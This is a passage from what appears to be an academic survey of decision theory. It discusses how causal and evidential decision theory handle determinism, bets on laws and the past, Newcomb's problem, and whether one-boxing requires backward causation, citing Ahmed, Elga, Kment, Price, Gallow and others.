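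So denying L would make her right whenever endorsing it would, and may make her right in other situations too. Suppose she is 90% confident of L and, independently, 95% confident that she will endorse it. Suppose also that if L is false, it would be false whatever she did. Then endorsing L would make her right with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and denying it with probability 0.855 + 0.1 = 0.955.

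Letting the past differ solves this problem, since L would then be true whichever act she chose. It also solves Suzie's problem, because P would then have been false if she had raised her hand. But it fails a third test, which Williamson and Sandgren call Betting on History. The scientist is now sure of determinism and has strong evidence that the universe was once in a particular state. If the past would have been different had she acted differently, she could have been right to deny that the universe was ever in that state, just as she could have been right to deny L when the past was held fixed. So even if this theory of counterfactuals suits ordinary speech, it is a poor guide to betting, because someone who follows it here loses money.

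### Elga's dilemma

Each of these cases targets a particular way of imagining a different act. Elga (2021) proves a more general result in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*. He calls a theory suppositional if it values an act by supposing that the agent performs it and then averaging over what might result. The supposition can follow any rule that produces ordinary probabilities and makes the act certain. EDT is suppositional, as are Gibbard and Harper's, Stalnaker's and Lewis's versions of CDT.

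Elga's two problems involve the same agent, beliefs and two acts. Let D be the claim that certain deterministic laws hold. The agent thinks D is more likely true than false. In the first problem, raising her hand endorses D and keeping it down denies D.

| Bet on the laws | D true | D false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | 1 | 0 |
| Keep hand down | 0 | 1 |

Let H be the claim that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand now. In the second problem, she greatly prefers H to be true, which is worth M to her, and slightly prefers to keep her hand down, which is worth T.

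| Newcomb on the past | H true | H false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | M | 0 |
| Keep hand down | M + T | T |

The second table has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with H in place of the million and raising her hand in place of one-boxing. She cannot influence what was true in 1900, so by the usual dominance argument she should keep her hand down. Elga asks for a rule of supposition under which she should keep her hand down in this problem and endorse D in the first.

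The probabilities that such a rule assigns can be set out as follows.

| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing that she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing that she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros follow from the definition of H. If D is true and she raises her hand, the world in 1900 must have been in a state that leads to her raising it, so H is true. If D is true and she keeps her hand down, H must be false. Each row adds up to 1.

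1. In the bet on the laws, raising her hand is worth a, the probability that D is true. Keeping it down is worth d + f, the probability that D is false. She should endorse D, so a must be greater than d + f.
2. In the Newcomb problem, raising her hand is worth M × (a + b) and keeping it down is worth M × d + T. She should keep it down, so a + b − d must be less than T/M.
3. The dominance argument holds however small T is compared with M. So a + b cannot be greater than d at all.
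4. It follows that a is no greater than d, and therefore no greater than d + f. This contradicts step 1.

The contradiction arises because two-boxing requires H to be at least as likely on the supposition that her hand stays down. But if her hand stays down and H is true, D must be false. A rule with this requirement therefore makes D look false whenever she considers denying it, so denying D looks like a good bet.

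Step 3 relies on the verdict holding for every ratio of the prizes. If M were always $1,000,000 and T always $1,000, both verdicts could hold, but only if endorsing D were less than 0.001 better than denying it. Someone who is 90% sure of D would find it hard to accept so small a difference.

Elga also proves that no rule can leave the probabilities of both H and D unchanged by the agent's choice. If she raises her hand, D entails H, so D is at most as probable as H. If she keeps it down, D entails that H is false, so D is at most as probable as the negation of H. The probabilities of H and its negation add up to 1, so if her choice changed neither H's probability nor D's, D's could be at most one half, but she thinks it is higher.

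| How the act is supposed | Bet on the laws | Newcomb on the past, with M much larger than T |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on it, as in EDT | Endorse D | One-box |
| Fix the past and allow a small miracle | Denying D is at least as good | Two-box |
| Fix the laws and let the past differ | Endorse D | One-box |

(The first row assumes that the act is not itself evidence about D.)

A causal decision theorist has to give up one of the two verdicts or stop using suppositional theories. One might give up two-boxing here because the agent's values are eccentric, since hardly anyone cares about the exact state of the world in 1900. Or one might hold the laws fixed in the first problem and the past fixed in the second. But this requires a general rule for when to hold each fixed, and Elga doubts that there is an obvious one for bets that combine the two problems. He does not choose among these options.

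### Keeping both the past and the laws

Williamson and Sandgren want to hold fixed everything the agent cannot influence. Their first proposal borrows impossible worlds from the philosopher Daniel Nolan. An impossible world is a description of a situation that could not obtain. In one such world, the past and the laws are as they actually are and determine that the scientist endorses L, but she denies L anyway. To constrain the reasoning, they count a world as less similar to ours the more impossibilities it contains. A world where Hobbes secretly squared the circle is fairly close to ours, while a world where every proposition is true is very distant.

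If impossible worlds are allowed, endorsing L would make the scientist right exactly when L is true. The proposal also avoids Elga's proof, because the agent can suppose that her hand stays down while H and D are both true, so the zeros in his table no longer hold.

Their second proposal uses only possible worlds and makes the bet about the laws of the actual world. When scientists debate the laws, they want to know the laws of this world, not those of whichever world would have existed if they had acted differently. A small miracle in another world doesn't change the laws of this one, so the bet pays the same way whatever the agent does. Williamson and Sandgren argue that betting instead on the laws of the world that would have existed isn't a genuine decision, because the act would alter the facts about what depends on the act.

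The second proposal is more natural, but neither helps Suzie. P already concerns the actual laws, and both proposals leave the past fixed, so raising her hand still dominates. For her case, the same two philosophers distinguish counterfactuals that matter to deliberation from those that do not (Sandgren and Williamson 2020, *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*). Suzie is certain that she could win $10 by raising her hand, or lose $10 by lowering it, only if a law failed, so she should ignore both outcomes. The remaining outcomes are losing $1 by raising her hand and winning $1 by lowering it.

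Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, shows that the repair is easy to get around. Let P now be the proposition that yesterday's state and the actual laws determine that the agent does not raise her arm. She is sure of determinism. Yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 40% chance of heads, and she hasn't seen the result. Raising her arm pays $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. Not raising it pays $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. If she raises her arm, P is false, so she wins only with heads, a 40% chance. If she doesn't, P is true, so she wins only with tails, a 60% chance. But either act could win or lose without breaking the laws, so the repaired theory gives her no outcome to ignore and agrees with ordinary CDT that she should raise her arm. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, worries instead that the theory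 may not recommend two-boxing in every Newcomb problem.

### Fusco: beliefs that shift during deliberation

Elga's proof assumes that the agent evaluates both problems with the same probabilities. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, by Fusco, denies that a causal decision theorist has to accept this assumption. Fusco relies on the repair that causal decision theorists use in cases such as Death in Damascus, where the agent updates her beliefs about the predictor's forecast as she leans toward an act. In Elga's problems, she updates her beliefs about the laws in the same way.

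In one of her examples, you live in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. If a very good predictor expected you to stay, the predictor left $10 in Hoboken, and if she expected you to go, she left $15 in Secaucus. Suppose you start out 75% confident that you will stay. CDT then values staying at about $7.50 and going at about $3.75. But if you set off for Secaucus anyway, you become more confident that the money is there, and when you arrive you will think you made the right choice.

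In a second problem, a predictor has put $20 in your bank account if she expected you to stay, and another $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever she expected. This is a Newcomb problem, and under CDT you should go. An agent with the same initial beliefs can therefore stay in the first problem and go in the second. By the time the agent acts, their beliefs about the forecast will differ between the two problems.

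The philosopher Brian Skyrms modeled deliberation as a series of small steps, in which the agent raises the probability of acts that look better than her current average. In the first problem, his agent ends up staying in Hoboken. Fusco's theory allows either choice if it still looks at least as good as the alternative once the agent is sure she will make it.

Fusco applies this to Elga's problems. In the bet on the laws, the agent leans toward raising her hand and becomes more confident of H. In the Newcomb problem, she leans toward keeping her hand down and becomes less confident of H. No single set of probabilities supports both choices, but the agent doesn't need one because her confidence in H shifts differently in each problem.

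If she faces both problems at once, the payoffs add up, and what CDT permits depends on their sizes. Suppose that keeping her hand down is worth $1,000. If being right about D is worth $2,000, keeping her hand down no longer dominates, and CDT can permit her to raise it. If being right about D is worth only $100, keeping her hand down still dominates.

Fusco is right about New Jersey, but her argument about the laws seems to have a gap. The agent's confidence in D stays above one half whichever act she leans towards, so she still cannot hold both H and D fixed. Suppose she is 90% confident of D and almost sure that she will raise her hand, so she is also about 90% confident of H. If she holds H fixed and supposes that she keeps her hand down, she must conclude that D is about 90% likely to be false. Denying D then looks at least as good as endorsing it. To get the intuitive answer, she has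 to hold D fixed and let H vary. In the Newcomb problem she has to do the opposite, and the shifts in her beliefs do not determine which she should do.

Fusco says her theory need not settle whether the past or the laws would have been different. The answer makes no difference to what you should do in the New Jersey case, but it does in the bet on the laws.

### Kment: different rules for different beliefs

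Kment accepts that the agent should hold fixed both the past and the laws, along with every other fact that her decision does not causally affect. If an act is compatible with all those facts, its value is the value of the outcome it would lead to given those facts. If the facts rule the act out, it has no such value. Since the agent does not know which acts are ruled out, she should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with the facts.

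Suzie can apply this to her bet by assuming that raising her hand is compatible with the past and the laws. Since she believes in determinism, she can infer that the past and the laws determine that she raises it. So P is false and she would lose $1. By the same reasoning, she would win $1 by lowering her hand.

For an agent who is certain of determinism, assuming that an act is compatible with the unaffected facts is equivalent to assuming that she performs it, so Kment's rule agrees with EDT. For an agent who is certain that those facts leave her choice open, the assumption adds nothing, and the rule agrees with CDT. In between, the value of an act is a weighted average:

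U(A) = w × (value of A under EDT, if the unaffected facts settle whether she does A) + (1 − w) × (value of A under CDT, if they do not)

The weight w is her probability that the unaffected facts settle the matter, given that they are compatible with A.

In Newcomb's problem, this means that most people who accept Kment's theory would in practice take one box. Suppose that the predictor is 99% reliable and the agent thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. If she is certain that nothing has settled her choice, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she is certain that something has settled it, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. If she also thinks she is equally likely to choose either way, whether or not determinism is true, she should take one box once her credence in determinism exceeds about 0.2%.

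The theory also has a surprising consequence for the laws. In one example, an agent knows that a random device chose which of three blackboards would carry a true message.

| Probability | Message |
|---|---|
| 60% | L is true, and the past and L determine that she denies L |
| 10% | L is true, and the past and L determine that she asserts L |
| 30% | L is false, and there is a one-in-seven chance that she asserts L |

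She is 70% confident of L, and her choice is no evidence about it. But to evaluate asserting L, she has to set aside the possibility of the first message, which rules that act out. This leaves 40% of the total probability, and L is true in only 10% of the total, so asserting L has a one-in-four chance of being right. To evaluate denying L, she sets aside the possibility of the second message. This leaves 90% of the total, and L is false in 30% of the total, so denying L has a one-in-three chance of being right. Kment concludes that she should deny L, and he finds this plausible on reflection. Others may take it as evidence against the theory, since she would be denying something she thinks is probably true.

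Another objection is that the theory makes too much of a small difference. Suppose an agent is certain that the unaffected facts give one of her options a 99% chance, then becomes certain that the chance is 99.9%, then 99.99%, and so on. The values of her options stay at $500,000 and $501,000 throughout, but jump to $990,000 and $11,000 when she becomes certain that the facts determine her choice. Kment replies that we should expect this. Until the last step, both acts are compatible with the unaffected facts, so she learns nothing about the box by assuming compatibility, whereas afterward she learns a great deal. This explains the jump, but whether the jump is reasonable still depends on whether an agent should evaluate acts under that assumption, and someone who finds the jump hard to believe has a reason to deny that she should.

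### Must a causal decision theorist disbelieve determinism?

Pruss argues that CDT makes no sense for an agent who believes in determinism. He imagines Fred, who cares only about your interests and knows everything except what you will choose and what your choice will cause. Ideally, you want to make the choice Fred would be most pleased to hear about. You don't know everything he knows, so you estimate which choice that is.

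If determinism is true, though, Fred can work out your choice from the past and the laws. Given what he knows, your other option is impossible, so the expected value conditional on your taking it is undefined, and you cannot compare the two options. Pruss thinks that even an agent who merely takes determinism seriously faces a problem, because there appears to be no way to include that possibility in the comparison. He concludes that CDT requires agents who disbelieve in determinism. If we can also choose rationally without being wrong about the basic structure of reality, determinism must be false.

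The argument works against one way of understanding CDT, on which the agent estimates a conditional expectation given all the facts that her choice does not affect. Lewis's small miracles lead to bad advice in the bet on the laws, but they still give each option a value under determinism. Kment starts from an ideal very close to Pruss's and shows how to include determinism in the comparison. The agent estimates each option's value on the assumption that the option has one, and for Suzie this gives a definite and sensible answer. So neither the general conclusion nor the further claim that determinism is false follows from the argument.

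Joyce reaches a milder conclusion about bets that depend on deterministic laws. He says that if the laws hold, the agent isn't really facing a choice, so she should consider only what happens if they don't. Kment objects with a bet on determinism itself. Betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 if it is false. Joyce's reasoning seems to recommend betting against determinism, even for someone who is almost certain it is true. Any theory that tells agents to disregard determinism when they choose faces the same objection.

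### Predictors that can be wrong

An intervention on a causal graph is much like a small miracle because it breaks the link from the agent's disposition to its act. This is harmless when no payoff depends on whether the link holds, but in the bet on the laws, breaking the link changes the payoff. In the bet on the past, raising the hand looks better only because the calculation includes outcomes that the laws do not allow. A theory that treats the act as a free variable therefore also needs a rule for what to hold fixed when it cannot hold both the past and the laws fixed. *Decision and foreknowledge* argues that some puzzles about knowing the future are problems for our theories of supposition, and the bet on the laws looks like a problem of the same kind. *Counterfactual Decision Theory* distinguishes theories based on counterfactuals from theories based on causes, because under determinism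 either the past or the laws depend counterfactually on the act, although the act causes neither.

All four outcomes of the ordinary Newcomb problem are possible, so there are none to exclude. A predictor who is right 99% of the time sometimes leaves the million for a two-boxer and sometimes leaves a one-boxer with nothing, and neither outcome requires a law of nature to fail. If determinism is true, the agent's exact history still allows only one choice, but she doesn't know that history, and what she does know is compatible with all four outcomes. Suzie's case therefore doesn't defeat the two-boxer's dominance argument unless one accepts something like Kment's rule, which also applies to fallible predictors.

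Ahmed has a version of his bet that does not assume determinism. Suppose the laws make a proposition Q about the distant past 80% likely to be false if Suzie raises her hand and 80% likely to be true if she lowers it.

| | Q true | Q false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | Win $3 | Lose $1 |
| Lower hand | Win $1 | Lose $3 |

Under CDT, Suzie should raise her hand, because that pays $2 more in either column. People who raise their hands lose 20 cents on average, while people who lower them gain 20 cents. Ahmed says that following CDT here still means betting against the laws of nature. But Suzie can win the $3 without any law failing, as one in five people who raise their hands do. Apart from the size of the prizes, this is an ordinary Newcomb problem with a predictor that is right 80% of the time, and two-boxers already accept CDT's recommendation in that problem.

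## Whether one-boxing requires backward causation

Someone who lowers her hand in Ahmed's bets, or takes one box in Newcomb's problem, acts as though she could still choose what happened earlier. Two-boxers often conclude that one-boxing requires a belief in backward causation, and a few one-boxers agree and accept the belief. Whether one-boxing does require it depends on what connects the choice to the earlier prediction, and there are at least four possibilities.

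| Connection | Example | Does the choice cause the earlier prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | A time traveler watches the agent choose, goes back a day and fills the box to match | Yes |
| Common cause | A predictor scans the agent's brain the day before and finds the state that will produce the choice | No |
| Evidence | Forecasts have matched choices 99% of the time | The record leaves this open |
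| Same computation | The predictor runs a copy of the agent's program, and the agent later runs the original | No |

Only the time traveler's story contains backward causation. The brain state comes before both the prediction and the choice and affects them both. The copy and the original give the same answer because they are the same program with the same input, and the later run has no effect on the earlier one. In all three stories, the choice is evidence of the prediction, so a one-boxer who relies on that evidence doesn't have to explain why the two are connected.

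### Paying for something in the past

Causalists argue that one-boxing makes sense only if the choice affects the past. A one-boxer gives up $1,000, which makes sense only if doing so helps to bring about something she wants. That could only be the million, and the predictor either put it in the box or didn't before she chose. Joyce adds that a one-boxer who has won the million must believe she would have won it whatever she did, so her choice cost her $1,000.

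The argument is valid, but evidential decision theorists reject the premise about when a cost is worth paying. They value one-boxing at $990,000 whether a time traveler, a brain scan or a copied program explains the predictor's record. The philosopher Terry Horgan took this position in 1981. Price (2011) reports in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* that Horgan recommended acting as if one's choice could influence the earlier prediction, while denying that his argument presupposed such influence. Horgan also complained that two-boxers defend their rule in a circle, because when asked why it matters what a one-boxer would have won by choosing differently, they answer with another counterfactual of the same kind.

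One-boxing is therefore consistent without backward causation. It may still be unreasonable, and a case in the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* isolates what two-boxers dislike about it. An agent may take one of two boxes, Lefty or Righty, which always hold equal amounts. Both hold $100 if a predictor expected her to take Lefty, and $10 if it expected her to take Righty. She is certain that the prediction is accurate. Under EDT, Lefty is worth $90 more than Righty, so she should be willing to pay almost $90 for the right to take it. Under CDT, the boxes are equally good, so she should pay nothing.

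Gallow grants that Lefty seems the better choice, but he thinks causalists should treat this as an illusion of control, in which the agent mistakes control over what she has reason to believe about the money for control over the money itself. He suggests imagining a friend choosing while you can see into both boxes. Whatever you see, a friend who pays $80 for Lefty seems to be throwing $80 away, because Righty holds the same amount. An evidentialist can reply that people who pay $80 for Lefty go home with $20, while people who take Righty for free go home with $10. Both descriptions are accurate without any appeal to backward causation.

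### A predictor that sends nothing into the past

Some philosophers have dismissed Newcomb's problem as physically impossible, at least with a perfect predictor. Schmidt (1998) tried to refute them in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation* by describing such a predictor in a classical, deterministic universe. His predictors are "dwarfs", whose bodies consist of particles many orders of magnitude smaller than ours. For decades they have recorded the motion of the larger particles that make up human beings. From these records, their computer can work out every chemical and nuclear reaction in a person's body up to 24 hours ahead. They play the game as follows:

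1. A day before the player chooses, the dwarfs predict whether she will take a cheque for £1,000. They write a second cheque, for £1,000,000 if she will leave the first one and for £0 if she will take it.
2. They put the second cheque in an open box. It consists entirely of their own tiny particles, so no human instrument can detect it.
3. The player has one minute to take the £1,000 cheque or leave it. If she leaves it, it burns.
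4. She carries the other box to a bank, where the dwarfs exchange the tiny cheque for an ordinary one.

Schmidt keeps the dwarfs from spoiling their own predictions by limiting how they can interfere with the world. They can only nudge our particles slightly, and a nudge takes more than 24 hours to change even one nuclear reaction. When they need to burn a cheque, they start a day and a minute in advance. The story has no particles that travel faster than light and no paths through spacetime that lead back to where they started, so nobody can send a message to the past.

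Schmidt nevertheless thinks that the player influences what the dwarfs wrote, in one sense of "influence". He treats causation as a practical concept and asks what people would come to believe after thousands had played and the dwarfs had never been wrong. He says that being willing to leave the £1,000 *in order that* the dwarfs will have written a million strongly suggests that you believe you can affect the past. He accepts that the story involves no backward causation in other senses of "causation".

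The story answers the charge of impossibility, at least for a classical universe. It gives less support to the backward causation in Schmidt's title. Every process in the story runs forward in time, from the state of the player's body to the dwarfs' forecast and, separately, to her choice. Horgan could leave the £1,000 on the table every year and still deny that he was affecting anything. The player's behavior shows a belief in backward causation only if acting for the sake of something amounts to treating one's act as its cause.

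### Dummett's dancing chief

Years before Nozick published Newcomb's problem, Dummett asked whether anyone could sensibly act for the sake of a past event. In *Bringing About the Past* (1964), he imagined a tribe that sends its young men on a lion hunt to prove their courage. They travel for two days, hunt for two days and take two days to return. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, although the hunt is over after four. In his experience, the men turn out to have been brave when he dances and not when he doesn't.

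The chief's critics object that by the fifth day the men either have been brave or have not, so further dancing is either redundant or useless. This objection needs the premise that the men's courage does not depend on the last two days of dancing, which is what the chief and his critics disagree about. Without such a premise, the same reasoning would show that a soldier should never buy armor, since he will either survive tomorrow's battle or not. Nobody accepts that conclusion, because whether he survives may depend on the armor.

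A better objection is that the chief could test his belief by finding out how the men behaved before he decides whether to dance. If he learned that they had been cowards and then danced anyway, the correlation would fail. Philosophers call this bilking. Dummett concluded that the belief is coherent only if the chief cannot find out what happened independently of deciding whether to dance. Newcomb's problem meets this condition as long as the box is sealed, and Schmidt's game meets it because nobody can see the cheque. If the box were transparent, an agent who saw the million could take both boxes. Price doubts that someone facing transparent boxes could believe the usual story about the predictor and still think she had a choice.

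An earlier example of Dummett's comes closer to Newcomb's problem. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it does not contain a bill. He has strong grounds for believing in this regularity but can find no ordinary explanation for it. Dummett thought it would be rational for him to keep saying "Click!". *"Click!" Bait for Causalists* (Price and Liu 2018) turns this into a Newcomb problem by charging him tuppence each time he says it. Whatever is in the envelope, he would be tuppence richer if he kept quiet, but people who pay to say "Click!" get no bills.

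Dummett shows that acting for a past outcome can be coherent. His argument gives less support to one-boxing when the predictor has scanned the agent's brain, because he assumed that no ordinary causal explanation was available and the scan provides one. Dummett still defended one-boxing in two papers he wrote in the 1980s. He also thought that arguments about the word "cause" missed the point, which for him was always whether the action made sense. In 1954 he called the envelope case "quasi-causation", because he thought a cause must start a process that leads to its effect, but by 1964 he was willing to speak of backward causation.

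### Price: treating the choice as a cause

Price supplies the assumption that Schmidt needed. On his account, B depends causally on A if and only if an expert would treat A as evidence about B when working out, from the agent's point of view, how good it would be to do A. He calls this view EviCausalism. Like Fernandes's similar account, it makes one-boxing a cause of the million when the predictor is good enough, so CDT and EDT both recommend one-boxing. A one-boxer who accepts this account will also reject Joyce's claim that she would have won the million anyway, and will say that she would have been almost $1,000,000 poorer if she had taken both boxes.

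This claim is about what it means to believe that one thing causes another, and it doesn't change the physics. Schmidt's dwarfs would work exactly as before, but the player who leaves the £1,000 would count as causing them to have written a million.

An obvious objection is that the account makes giving up smoking a cause of lacking the gene for cancer. Price replies that if a random device decided who smokes, the people assigned not to smoke would carry the gene as often as everyone else, so the correlation would disappear. He argues that a deliberating agent is in the same position as someone whose act is random, so she should ignore the correlation. If her act were correlated with an earlier fact that she could discover before deciding, she could break the correlation by choosing the other act.

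Price's account supports one-boxing only against extraordinary predictors. He expects a correlation to survive the test of random assignment only if the predictor can foresee the random device's result as well as the agent's ordinary choices. Schmidt's dwarfs could do this, since a coin toss is as predictable to them as a person. A psychologist who relied on interviews could not, and Price thinks even an evidentialist should take both boxes against such a predictor.

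Other evidentialists have good reason to reject the test. If the psychologist is right about 95% of people who make up their own minds, then those of them who take one box usually get the million. She would fail with people who toss coins, but that does not make her less reliable about an agent who is deliberating. Price would reply that agents cannot treat their own choice as something a psychologist could predict while they are still making it. That reply depends on the claim that people cannot have beliefs about what they will do while they are deliberating about it, which Joyce and Hájek reject.

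One could also reserve the word "cause" for influences that run forward in time. Price accepts this, as long as one admits that it is then sometimes rational to ignore causes. He compares this to a dispute about objective chance. Suppose a trustworthy crystal ball shows that a fair coin will land tails. Lewis would say that the chance of tails is still one half but that one should bet on tails anyway, while the philosopher Ned Hall would say that the chance itself has changed. They use "chance" differently but would place the same bet. Price thinks it matters just as little whether one calls Newcomb's problem a case of backward causation or an exception to CDT.

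### The dilemma for objective causation

Most causal decision theorists think that causal relations are objective and that agents ought to be guided by them. Price and Liu ask whether it is rational to do A for the sake of B because A causes B, or whether A counts as a cause of B because it is rational to do A for the sake of B. They argue that causal decision theorists face a problem whichever answer they give.

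If causation is more basic than rational action, the causalist needs a way of identifying causes that does not mention rational action, such as a rule that causes never come after their effects. She must also explain why rational agents should always respect that rule. The man with the envelopes knows that the letter was sealed before he says "Click!", and it is not obvious why this should stop him from saying it.

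Suppose instead that rationality comes before causation, so the causalist has to know which choice is rational before she can say whether the choice causes the million. She then can't use CDT to show that two-boxing is rational. Price and Liu presume that EDT is the only account of rationality left to her, in which case one-boxing is rational and the choice is a cause of the million.

They argue this through a character called Devi, who asks the causalist to predict who will end up better off. If the causalist can show, without relying on disputed causal claims, that one-boxers will do no better than two-boxers, Devi concedes. She therefore smokes in the gene case, where people who give up smoking to avoid cancer get it just as often as they would have anyway. But if the causalist admits that one-boxers will be richer, Devi insists that the choice causes the million. The causalist can't stipulate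 that causation works normally in the example, since Devi takes the one-boxers' riches as a sign that it doesn't.

The causalist's best reply is to say that causes come first and explain why agents should care about them. On Gallow's view, they should care because an act is worth doing for what it would bring about. He illustrates this with an informed friend, an example that also applies to Newcomb's problem. A friend who can see into the opaque box will want you to take both boxes whether she sees a million or nothing. You know this without hearing from her, and it would be strange to act against the advice of someone who shares your goals, knows more than you do and would say the same thing whatever she saw.

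This reply gives people with the ordinary view of causation a good reason to care about causes when they act, but it does not give Devi a reason to adopt that view. The friend should hold fixed only the facts that do not depend on the choice she is advising on. If she knows that a student will pass an exam because he is going to study, she should not tell him that studying is a waste of time. Devi will say that the contents of the box also depend on your choice, so the friend who sees a million should be glad that you are about to take one box.

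Price and Liu's argument has two weak points. First, they assume that someone who puts rationality first will end up as an evidentialist. The informed friend might instead persuade her that two-boxing is rational, and she might conclude that the choice does not cause the contents. Second, they compare the two-boxer to a gambler who sees in a reliable crystal ball that a fair coin will land tails and still accepts an even bet on heads. But the gambler ignores what he has learned about the coin, while the two-boxer accepts the predictor's record and fully expects the opaque box to be empty. She denies only that this expectation is a reason to leave the $1,000. The dilemma does show that a causalist can't settle the dispute just by pointing out that the choice comes after the prediction.

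### Choosing with knowledge of the future

Crystal balls and time travelers seem to make the causalist's position harder to defend, because they give agents information that is normally available only after they act. Gallow defines foreknowledge as knowledge of a future event, caused by the event itself. Such cases therefore involve backward causation, from the event to the crystal ball's report, but it doesn't follow that the agent's choice causes anything in the past that she cares about.

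Price uses a crystal ball example to argue that Lewis's views conflict with each other. God offers you a free bet on a fair coin, and a winning bet pays $100 on heads or $50 on tails. Satan, who has a crystal ball, truthfully tells you that when you bet, the coin lands tails 99% of the time. Betting on heads then has an expected value of $1, and betting on tails $49.50. Lewis thought that evidence of this kind should override the chances, so by his own view he should bet on tails.

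Now suppose you may also decline to bet. Satan's information is about what happens *if* you bet, but Lewis's formula requires probabilities that do not depend on the act. Price says the only such probability is one half. Heads is then worth $50 and tails $25, so you should bet on heads. It is hard to believe that adding an option nobody would take could reverse the right choice between the other two.

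A causalist can avoid this by assigning probabilities to her own acts. If b is her probability of betting, then her overall probability of heads is 0.01 × b + 0.5 × (1 − b). Tails is the better bet when this is below one third, which happens when b exceeds about 34%. Since the bet is free, she should be almost certain that she will take it, so CDT also recommends tails. Price would object that a deliberating agent has no such probabilities, but a causalist need not agree.

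In another version, the coin determines whether an opaque box will contain $1,000,000, and the crystal ball shows a 99% correlation between one-boxing and the coin result that puts the money in it. CDT recommends taking both boxes. But this is Newcomb's problem with a coin in place of the predictor, so anyone who accepts two-boxing in Newcomb's problem can accept it in this case too.

This is Gallow's general thesis: foreknowledge raises no problem for CDT that it did not already have. He argues for it through several cases.

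A fair coin is about to be tossed, and you can pay $50 for a bet that returns $150 on heads. An oracle who sees the future tells you that the coin will land tails. If the calculation uses the coin's chances, the bet is worth $25 and CDT recommends it, which is absurd. Gallow blames the assumption that the chances alone determine what would happen if you bet. Your bet has no effect on how the coin lands, so you should hold the result fixed when you suppose that you bet. The bet is then worth −$50. Causalists should reason this way even without oracles, because if you turn down a bet on heads and the coin lands heads, you would have won had you bet.

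He and Hitchcock disagree about a case involving Christmas presents. Santa has given a toy to either you or your sister and a lump of coal to the other, and you think each of you is equally likely to have the toy. You may put a decorative sticker on either gift. An oracle then tells you that the gift you put the sticker on will contain the toy. Hitchcock's rule and ordinary CDT use this same information in a different order.

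- **Ordinary CDT** takes account of the oracle's report first. This leaves two possibilities, in which the toy and the sticker are both yours or both your sister's. If you think them equally likely, you have a 50% chance of the toy, and moving the sticker in your imagination does not change it.
- **Hitchcock's rule** first supposes that you put the sticker on your own gift, and only then takes account of the report. Since the stickered gift has the toy, you are certain to get it. By the same steps, you are certain not to get it if you put the sticker on your sister's gift.

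Most people would probably put the sticker on their own gift, and one unpublished paper argues that doing so causes Santa to have chosen differently. Gallow replies that this is the illusion of control again, and that a causalist indifferent between Lefty and Righty should be indifferent about the sticker. The cases are parallel, but Gallow assumes the sticker has no influence on Santa, which Price would dispute. The parallel will therefore persuade only people who already share Gallow's view of Lefty and Righty.

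Sometimes the event that the agent foresees depends on her choice. A pauper is about to go into battle. His chance of survival is 90% if he spends his savings on armor and 10% if he doesn't, and the oracle tells him that he will survive. If he buys the armor, it may well be the reason he survives, even though buying it seems pointless given what the oracle told him. Gallow supposes that the pauper values survival ten times as much as his savings. CDT then favors buying if the pauper is more than 20% confident that he will buy, and not buying if he is less confident. Gallow thinks this sensitivity to the agent's own predictions is a defect in CDT. It is an old one, though, since Death in Damascus shows the same kind of sensitivity without an oracle.

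Stern's rule instead holds foreknowledge fixed while the agent compares her options. Suppose smoking causes cancer by blackening the lungs, and the oracle tells a woman that her lungs will blacken. Stern thinks she may as well smoke. Gallow objects that if hardly anything else blackens lungs, hers will probably blacken *because* she smokes, and that deciding not to smoke would give her reason to doubt the oracle. This seems right. He also points out that if the oracle tells someone she will be $100 richer in ten minutes, Stern's rule permits her to take $1 instead of $100, because it treats the $100 gain as guaranteed.

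Time travel could also let people arrange their own evidence. *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* (Bourne and Caddick Bourne 2024) discusses an example from Nikk Effingham. A man's future self appears, dying of radiation sickness, and says that a nuclear war will kill everyone. Nobody can change the past, so the man must eventually make this visit. But his friends could bring it about without a war by poisoning him with polonium, tricking him into believing that the war has happened, and sending him back in time. Everyone else would live. Effingham thinks that they should do this, and that even a causal decision theorist can agree.

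In this case the friends' poisoning does cause something earlier, the arrival of a sick man with a false story. But it does not stop anyone from launching missiles, which is what the friends care about. A causalist can therefore treat the poisoning as she treats one-boxing, as an act that produces good news without causing the good outcome.

Bourne and Caddick Bourne maintain that two-boxing remains defensible in cases of time travel and foreknowledge. They think such cases mainly make the losing side look more absurd, which does not make it irrational. When one-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich, two-boxers can ask why one-boxers aren't $1,000 richer. Each question is embarrassing only by the asker's own standards. This describes the deadlock fairly, but knowing that either choice can look absurd will not help an agent facing Newcomb's problem to choose.

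### Reversible physics and agents as time travelers

A looser argument for backward causation is that, because physical laws are reversible, we could say a later event caused an earlier one, rather than the reverse. On this reading, taking one box caused the box to be full.

The equations allow this way of talking, but it is too broad, because it applies to every pair of events that the laws connect, including those in Nozick's story about the would-be academic. His choice of baseball would cause his father not to have had the gene, so he would have the same reason to give up scholarship that the one-boxer has to give up $1,000. The advocate of the backward reading needs some way to separate the two cases, and reversibility does not provide one. If someone picks out Newcomb's problem because the choice there is good evidence of the contents, then the argument depends on the evidence, as Price's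 account does.

Another suggestion is that agency is itself a kind of time travel. An agent predicts the consequences of its possible actions and chooses an action because of them. In that sense, the consequence causes the action that precedes it.

Taken literally, this confuses a consequence with a model of it. A student studies because she expects an exam next week, and she would have studied even if the university had later cancelled it. Her expectation comes before her studying, and any exam comes after it. People who describe agency in this way can accept the correction, since they also say that an abstract model of the consequences comes before the action and the physical consequences come later.

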